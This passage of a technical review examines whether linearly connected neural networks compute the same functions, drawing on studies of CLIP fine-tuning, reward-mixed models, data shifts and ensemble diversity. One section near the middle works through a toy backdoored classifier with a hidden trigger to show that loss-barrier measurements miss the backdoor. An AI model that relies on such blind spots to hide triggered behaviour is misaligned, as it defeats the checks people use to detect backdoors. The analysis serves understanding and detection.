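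Ramé and colleagues mainly report the accuracy of the averaged network, not interpolation barriers. For pairs of networks, *Model soups* also compares the accuracy of the network halfway between them with the average of their two accuracies. The halfway network's gain over that average tended to be larger when fine-tuning had moved the two networks in more different directions from their common starting point.

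### A dip in the loss can reveal a difference

The ordinary barrier measures only how far the loss rises along the path between two networks, so it does not capture any drop, even though a drop can show that the networks differ. An approximation in *Model soups* implies that if the class scores change linearly along the path, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss equals V, a measure of how much the endpoints' class scores differ. V is the variance of the score differences across classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities and averaged over the inputs. If V is roughly constant along the path, the loss at the halfway point is about V/8 below the average of the endpoint losses.

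With V = 0.4, the dip is 0.05 deep. With V = 0, the path is flat and the endpoints give the same probabilities on every test input. The barrier is zero in both cases, so the depth of any dip is worth reporting, after checking that the halfway network's class scores match the average of the endpoints' scores. Without that check, a dip is hard to interpret, because Kiss and colleagues found gains near the endpoints that did not seem to come from combining two networks' answers.

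### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies an image without fine-tuning by choosing the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits the image best. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and interpolated between the original and fine-tuned models.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Halfway |
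|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Newly collected photographs | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Artistic renditions | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| Sketches | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| Objects in varied scenes | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| Photographs an older network misclassified | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered it on four of the five shifted datasets, by as much as 12.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy along the path was never below the weighted average of the endpoints on any of the six datasets. The accuracy barrier was therefore zero even on the shifted data, where the two networks differ most, and the difference is visible only in the endpoint scores.

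The halfway network can outperform both endpoints because each endpoint tends to be more confident than the other on the data where it is more accurate. Suppose that, on a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model gives "lemon" a score of 8 and "ball" a score of 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 4. The average scores are 5.5 for "lemon" and 3 for "ball", so the more confident model's answer wins. If only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights gives exactly these average scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

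This pair arguably does not test the sufficiency claim, because the zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet and is much less accurate there. A comparison between fine-tuned models avoids this problem. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. The resulting models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. *Model soups* maps the loss around two models fine-tuned with the same two learning rates and shows a single bowl, on both ImageNet and shifted data. The two papers used different versions of CLIP, so no single pair was shown to have both the shared bowl and the large gap on shifted data, but the results suggest that such pairs exist.

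These models clearly compute different functions, but it is harder to tell which invariances differ because the shifted datasets change many attributes at once. A controlled test would change only the texture or the background in one set of photographs.

Changing the cues in the training images may sometimes break the connection. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a CLIP model fine-tuned on masked images. An equal average of this model's weights and the zero-shot model's weights was no longer close to the best mixture, and the paper suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have left the usual basin. This is consistent with the change of cues raising the barrier, but the best mixture can also shift without any barrier, for example because one endpoint has become much better than the other.

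### Models trained for different rewards

Networks can stay connected even when they are trained for different goals. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune copies of pretrained models, training each copy to earn a higher score, or reward, of a different kind. For news summaries written by the language model LLaMA-7b, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. For a model that locates objects in pictures, the rewards were accuracy on small objects and accuracy on large ones. For a simulated walking figure, one reward counted only speed and the other also penalized forceful movements.

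They call two copies A and B connected if, for every reward R and every t between 0 and 1,

R((1 − t)A + tB) ≥ (1 − t)·R(A) + t·R(B)

This amounts to a barrier of zero for each reward separately. Rame and colleagues report that the condition held across their tasks, but most of their plots provide a weaker test, showing one reward against the other with the mixed models above the straight line between the endpoints. If A has rewards of (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), a halfway model with (0.3, 0.9) lies above the line, but its first reward is below the 0.5 that the condition requires. For image captions, they also plotted each reward against t, which gives more direct evidence. One training reward changed in a straight line and the other along a smooth curve.

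Training for different goals need not create a barrier. Suppose a model has one weight w, and the two rewards are −w² and −(w − 1)². The best weight is 0 for the first reward and 1 for the second. Halfway between them, both rewards are −0.25, which is better than each reward's endpoint average of −0.5. Rame and colleagues prove a similar approximate result for quadratic rewards, an assumption they consider realistic when the copies stay close in weight space. Their LLaMA copies probably did, because training changed only small sets of added weights.

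The copies differ in function by design. In the object-finding task, they also respond differently to object size, since training for small objects lowered accuracy on large ones.

A similar argument applies to models trained for different tasks, including language models. Crisostomi treats the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights as an approximate gradient. Suppose that each of two copies takes one training step of size η from the same weights θ₀, on tasks with losses L₁ and L₂. Their average is

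θ₀ − (η/2)·(∇L₁(θ₀) + ∇L₂(θ₀))

A single copy would arrive at exactly this point after one step on the average of the two losses. After many steps the match is only approximate. The same thesis merges language models to transfer mathematical skill from one language to another, including Japanese. It searches over ways of merging, so a successful merged model does not show that the straight path between the originals has no barrier.

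### Networks trained on different data

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, tested whether differences in the training data create barriers. They made two copies of an untrained network, trained each on a different part of a dataset, and measured loss and accuracy along the path between the trained copies.

One experiment split CIFAR-10 into two parts. Either both parts had the same mix of classes, or classes common in one part were rare in the other, in proportions of 80 to 20. The accuracy columns compare the interpolated network with the average of its endpoints, in percentage points.

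| Network | Barrier, same mix | Accuracy, same mix | Barrier, opposite mix | Accuracy, opposite mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| VGG-19 | 0.27 | −24.6 | 0.29 | −27.6 |
| ResNet-10 | 0.12 | −4.0 | 1.8 | −32.3 |

The same difference in training data produced a large barrier for ResNet-10 and none for VGG-11. A zero barrier between two VGG-11 networks therefore does not show that they were trained on similar data. However, Hepburn and colleagues did not test whether the two networks had learned different cues.

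The size of the training batches also matters. With the same mix of classes, VGG-11 had a barrier of 1.05 and lost 43 points of accuracy when each batch contained 32 images, but had no barrier with 1,024. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to the noise in each training step, which they estimate as

noise = step size × (number of training images / batch size − 1)

For 25,000 images, the larger batch reduces the noise by a factor of about 33. Two copies trained on different data can therefore be connected or disconnected depending on how noisy their training was.

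An interpolated network can also perform poorly when the loss barrier is low. In another experiment, Hepburn and colleagues trained networks on satellite images of the same places taken at different light frequencies. The loss barriers were close to zero, but the interpolated networks had up to 15% lower average precision, a measure suited to images with several labels. The drop was largest when the frequencies were far apart. Fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 16 points of accuracy along a path with no loss barrier.

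Hepburn and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to overfitting. Suppose an overfitted ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the 60% of test images it gets right and 0.001 on the rest. Its mean loss is about 2.77, while a network that just guesses, giving every class a probability of 0.1, has a loss of only 2.30. Accuracy could therefore fall from 60% to 10% along the path while the loss went down. Measuring on training data can reveal this. In one of their examples, the path was flat on test data but had a barrier on training data, where accuracy fell by about 80%.

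### Shared features, different emphasis

A defender of the sufficiency claim could reply that these connected networks share most of their computation and differ only in how much weight they give to each part. Neyshabur and colleagues provide some support for this. They scored the similarity of networks' internal signals from 0 to 1. After the first group of layers, two copies fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.01. After the last group, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. The copies seem to share their early features much more than the later ones, which are closer to the final decision.

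Shared mistakes provide weaker support. Hepburn and colleagues found that two connected ResNet-22 networks gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, compared with about 10% for two networks from different starting weights. But the connected networks were all interpolated between the same two endpoints, so some similarity was inevitable, and these figures are little evidence of how similar the endpoints were.

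Networks that compute the same features can still give different answers if they weight those features differently. The two boat-and-plane networks computed the same shape and background scores but used different ones to decide. They might share a mechanism if that means computing the same features, but not if it means reaching decisions in the same way. The effect of such differences can be large, since HANS scores varied widely even within Juneja and colleagues' larger group of connected text classifiers.

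The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that connected copies of a pretrained network mostly reuse the same features. This is plausible, but the shared pretraining is already a reason to expect it, without any barrier measurement. A low barrier also doesn't require similar weights. Hepburn and colleagues found fully connected networks whose weight vectors were nearly at right angles, with almost no barrier between them.

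### Measuring the barrier on shifted data

Measuring the barrier on shifted data as well as ordinary data can reveal some differences between connected networks, when the interpolated network does worse than the endpoints on the shifted data. For example, Li and Shen's interpolated Pythia-1B model did much worse on science questions than one would expect from its low barrier on WikiText.

Checking for a barrier on shifted data fails to reveal a difference between two networks when performance changes steadily from one endpoint to the other, or improves in between. The two CLIP models had no accuracy barrier on any shifted dataset, and Juneja and colleagues found no peak on HANS between text classifiers with different strategies. The check is therefore a useful addition to the endpoint scores but cannot replace them. The first step in finding out whether two networks behave differently on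 sketches is to test both on sketches and count how often they disagree.

Finding a difference on rare inputs requires knowing which inputs to test, which is hardest when someone has hidden the difference on purpose. A backdoored network behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives an answer chosen by the attacker. The average of a backdoored network and a clean one can keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs whether or not the backdoor still works.

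Suppose two networks for a two-class task are identical except for one weight in the last layer. Both contain a neuron that outputs 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight from this neuron to the score of the wrong class is 0 in the clean network and 10 in the backdoored one. On images without the trigger, every network on the interpolation path between them gives the same output, so the barrier is zero for any number of these images.

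Now suppose the correct class normally leads by 4 points. When the trigger is present, the lead at t is 4 − 10t, so the backdoor works whenever t is above 0.4. It works in the halfway network (t = 0.5) but not in the network at t = 0.3.

| t | Loss with the trigger | Weighted average of the endpoint losses | Answer with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Correct |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.81 | Correct |
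| 0.5 | 1.31 | 3.01 | Wrong |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Wrong |

The loss barrier is zero even on images with the trigger. Accuracy has a barrier on those images because it drops from 100% to zero just past t = 0.4, where the weighted average of the two networks' accuracies is about 60%. But anyone who has images with the trigger can find the backdoor without interpolating, by running the backdoored network on them. The two networks differ in function, in their invariance to the trigger and in their internal computation, and no measurement of the endpoints or the path on ordinary images would reveal these differences.

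## How much networks in one connected region can differ

A low barrier does not guarantee that two networks share a mechanism, but connected networks might still be more alike than unconnected ones. How much more alike they are determines how much evidence a low barrier provides. Most measurements of how much networks differ come from research on ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. An ensemble is more accurate than its members only if they make different mistakes, so researchers need ways to measure these differences.

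### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure is prediction disagreement, the share of test inputs on which two networks choose different classes. It depends heavily on accuracy. If two networks with accuracies a and b make independent errors on a task with C classes, their expected disagreement is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)·(C − 2)/(C − 1)

On a ten-class task, two networks with independent errors would be expected to disagree on 19% of inputs if both are 90% accurate, and on 62% if both are 60% accurate. A disagreement of 15% would therefore mean nearly independent errors for the more accurate pair, but very similar answers for the less accurate one. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gives the formula for these expected rates, and divides disagreement by the error rate to account for differences in accuracy.

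Jensen-Shannon divergence also registers differences in confidence. It measures how far the predictions p₁ to p_M of M networks are from their average p̄:

JS = (1/M)·(KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p̄))

KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all classes. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.06, although both networks choose the same class. Some papers don't divide by M, the number of networks, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

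Ensemble gain is the accuracy of the ensemble minus the mean accuracy of its members. Suppose three networks each misclassify one of three images. If each network misclassifies a different image, a majority vote classifies all three correctly, and the gain is 33 percentage points. If they all give the same wrong answer on the same image, the gain is zero.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measure the corresponding reduction in loss. When an ensemble averages its members' class scores, this reduction depends only on how their predictions differ, not on which answers are correct. If the class scores change linearly along the path between two networks, the reduction equals the amount by which the loss at the midpoint falls below the two networks' average loss.

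### Little variety around a single solution

Fort and colleagues compared independently trained image classifiers with weight settings close to a single trained network. They found the nearby settings by moving the weights in random directions, switching off random neurons, and drawing random weights to imitate how the network's weights had varied late in training. At similar accuracy, these settings disagreed with the original network less than independently trained networks did. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

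They also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training data. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for groups of five networks.

| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
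| Random draws that keep the main correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Random draws for each weight separately | 0.034 |

Independent runs were thus 2.5 to 11 times as diverse as the other groups. Fort and colleagues concluded that ensembles work well because independent runs reach different regions of weight space that contain different functions. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still gives this explanation.

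However, these experiments explored only the surroundings of a finished network. A connected region may extend much further and contain more varied networks.

### Ensembles restricted to one region

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested how accurate an ensemble can be when all its members stay in one connected region. They trained ResNet-20 networks and small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each ensemble had five members.

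Permutation was not enough to bring independent networks into one region. Without alignment, random mixtures of five ResNet-20 networks were on average 68 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the networks themselves. After joint alignment, the mixtures still lost 41 points. The two most accurate kinds of connected ensemble used other methods:

- Forked: the members share the start of training and then see the data in different orders. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the fork came after 40 of 190 passes over the data.
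- Distilled: the members fork in the same way, but each also learns to imitate an independently trained network from outside the region.

The training loss for a distilled member was

0.8·τ²·KL(outside network ‖ member) + 0.2·(loss on the correct labels)

Before comparing the two networks' predictions, Lion and colleagues divided all class scores by τ = 3, which makes the probabilities more even. The outside network's small probabilities for wrong classes then have more influence on the member.

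In both these kinds of ensemble, random mixtures of the members' weights were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the members. This test averages over mixtures, so it is more lenient than measuring a barrier. As a control, Lion and colleagues also applied distillation to independent networks.

| ResNet-20 ensemble, CIFAR-100 | Mean member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble gain |
|---|---|---|---|
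| Independent | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| Forked | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
| Forked and distilled | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |
| Independent and distilled | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |

The forked ensemble was 2.2 points less accurate than the independent one, and distillation reduced the difference to 0.6 points. Lion and colleagues conclude that one region contains enough diversity, in principle, to match an ensemble from several regions. Distillation hardly improved the independent ensemble, so they attribute the forked ensemble's improvement to knowledge from outside the region.

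The ensemble gains suggest instead that the connected ensemble improved because its members became more accurate, while their mistakes overlapped about as much as before. Distillation raised the members' mean accuracy by 1.80 points but their ensemble's accuracy by only 1.64. Averaging the predictions removed 9.0% of the members' errors both with and without distillation.

The control fits this explanation. Distillation also made the independent networks 1.76 points more accurate individually, but the gain from ensembling them shrank by 1.49 points, so their ensemble barely improved. After distillation, the independent and connected networks were about equally accurate individually, but ensembling added a point more accuracy for the independent ones.

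There is still some evidence that the outside networks contributed diversity. Distillation reduced the independent ensemble's gain by about a third but the connected ensemble's by only 7%. Imitating different outside networks may have kept the connected members from becoming more alike. Distilling all the connected members from the same outside network would test this. If the gain fell well below 2.23 points, the variety of outside networks would have mattered.

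The ensemble gains for the other datasets and for vision transformers follow the same pattern.

| Network and data | Independent | Forked | Forked and distilled | Independent and distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 7.49 | 4.03 | 3.92 | 4.64 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 2.67 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 4.97 | 2.91 | 2.58 | 3.72 |
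| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 8.48 | 4.14 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

In all six comparisons, forked ensembles had 49% to 72% of the gain of independent ones. Distillation never increased the gain of a connected ensemble. It also closed less of the accuracy gap for vision transformers than for ResNet-20. On Tiny ImageNet, the distilled transformer ensemble reached 42.3% and the independent one 44.1%, while the two ResNet-20 ensembles were only 0.2 points apart. Lion and colleagues acknowledge that the results are less clear for transformers.

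The experiments show that, at least for ResNet-20, one connected region can contain an ensemble almost as accurate as an ensemble of independently trained networks. But the connected ensemble's members are individually more accurate and less varied, so the result does not show that the region contains networks computing the same functions as those outside it. A direct test would be to measure whether each distilled member agrees more often with the outside network it was distilled from than with the others.

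### Diversity, shared training and barrier height

Lion and colleagues also varied when the ResNet-20 networks forked during training on CIFAR-100. Networks that forked later were better connected and had lower Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both differences could result from the longer shared training, so the experiment does not show that connectivity limits diversity.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of shared training in small language models. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of diversity that forked models lose is approximately

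0.857·(share of training before the fork)^0.445

According to the formula, models lose 8% of their diversity if they fork after 0.5% of training, 31% after 10%, and 63% after half, so diversity falls gradually as the fork comes later. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure barriers, so their results do not show where on this curve models become linearly connected. Diversity also depends on how much of the model can change after the fork. It was two to four times lower when the researchers trained only small sets of added weights than when they trained all the weights from the same checkpoint.

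The height of the barrier can also indicate how different two networks are. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical ResNet-20 copies on the same data in the same order. They slightly changed the weights of one copy at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar signals near the output, and pairs with less similar signals formed more accurate ensembles.

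This link between dissimilar signals and ensemble accuracy did not appear in vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Kwok and colleagues also note that even networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different signals. For ResNets, a lower barrier is therefore some evidence that two networks are more similar.

### Why training may stay in one part of a region

Ensembles give only a lower limit on how much networks in a region can differ, because ordinary training may explore little of it. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found more useful variety by changing how they searched. Their initial ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks, all fine-tuned from one pretrained network, were 0.17 to 2.42 points less accurate than ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

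They then fine-tuned one network as usual and trained the other four from that starting point, with settings that let them move further. On SUN-397, a collection of scene photographs, this raised ensemble accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% for separately pretrained networks. The networks stayed connected at the best settings, but larger steps took them out of the region and lowered both individual and ensemble accuracy. The method also slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks pretrained with labels.

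Differences in curvature may be one reason why ordinary training explores so little, according to *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. The paper illustrates the idea with a loss that has two weights:

L(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x²

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so this line is the flat floor of a valley, and g(y) sets how steep the walls are at each point along it. Noise of strength T, which stands for the randomness of training, keeps pushing x away from zero. The average of x² is T/g(y), and the average force along the valley is

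−½·g′(y)·T/g(y)

This force, which exists only when there is noise, pushes y toward places where the walls are less steep, even though the floor is flat. (The paper omits the factor of ½, which changes the force's size but not its direction.) If the walls are four times as steep in the middle of the valley as at its ends, the weights spend half as much time in a stretch of the middle as in an equally long stretch at an end.

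The paper found a similar effect in image classifiers. Along curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks, the curvature of the loss rose sharply away from the endpoints. The researchers placed networks on such a path and continued training, returning the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back toward the nearer endpoint, even when the loss was higher there. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger steps, both of which make training noisier.

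A related pattern appeared on the straight path between copies of a ResNet-20 that shared early training and then trained separately. As the split moved later in training, the loss barrier between the copies disappeared before the peak in curvature did. Two copies can therefore be linearly connected and still have a region of higher curvature between them, which might keep each copy on its own side.

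This would help explain why a single training run finds so little variety, but the evidence is indirect. The drift experiments used curved paths and forced the networks to stay close to them. Without that constraint, training moved the weights away from the path. The paper also does not test whether networks on opposite sides of a curvature peak compute different functions.

### What diversity shows about mechanism

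If two networks disagree on even one input, they compute different functions. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a barrier of only 0.7 accuracy points between two fine-tuned copies of one model, even though the copies disagree on 8.3% of decisions. The halfway network disagrees with one copy on 4.2% of decisions and with the other on 4.7%. These add up to 8.9%, which is 0.6 points more than the disagreement between the copies, so at most 0.6% of the halfway network's answers match neither copy's. Along this path, the function changes mostly by switching from one copy's answers to the other's.

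We can infer much less about networks' invariances from their disagreement. Two networks that both classify boats and planes by the background may still disagree on foggy photographs, where the sea and the sky look alike. A network that classifies by shape and one that classifies by background agree on every clear photograph of a boat on water or a plane in the sky, so ensembling them gives no gain on those photographs.

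Mistakes that all members share do not contribute to diversity either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average member's avoidable loss into the part that ensembling removes, called the ensemble gain, and the part that remains. Five networks that rely on the background would all misclassify a plane pasted onto the sea, so the ensemble would make the same mistake. Their disagreement would be zero on such images, which are the ones that reveal which cue the networks use.

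For the same reason, high diversity between unconnected networks does not show that they use different mechanisms. Fort and colleagues trained their independent runs on the same data with the same method, so the networks may have learned the same cues and differed mainly in how they handled uncertain images. The ensemble results are good evidence that networks from one region tend to compute more similar functions, but they do not show that their invariances are more similar.

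Comparing disagreement before and after randomizing a cue is more informative. Suppose two networks accurately distinguish boats from planes but disagree on 8% of ordinary photographs. If one relies on shape and the other on the background, their disagreement should rise to about 50% when the backgrounds are randomized. If disagreement stays near 8%, they probably respond to the background in the same way, and their accuracy with randomized backgrounds can then be used to tell whether both use it or both ignore it.
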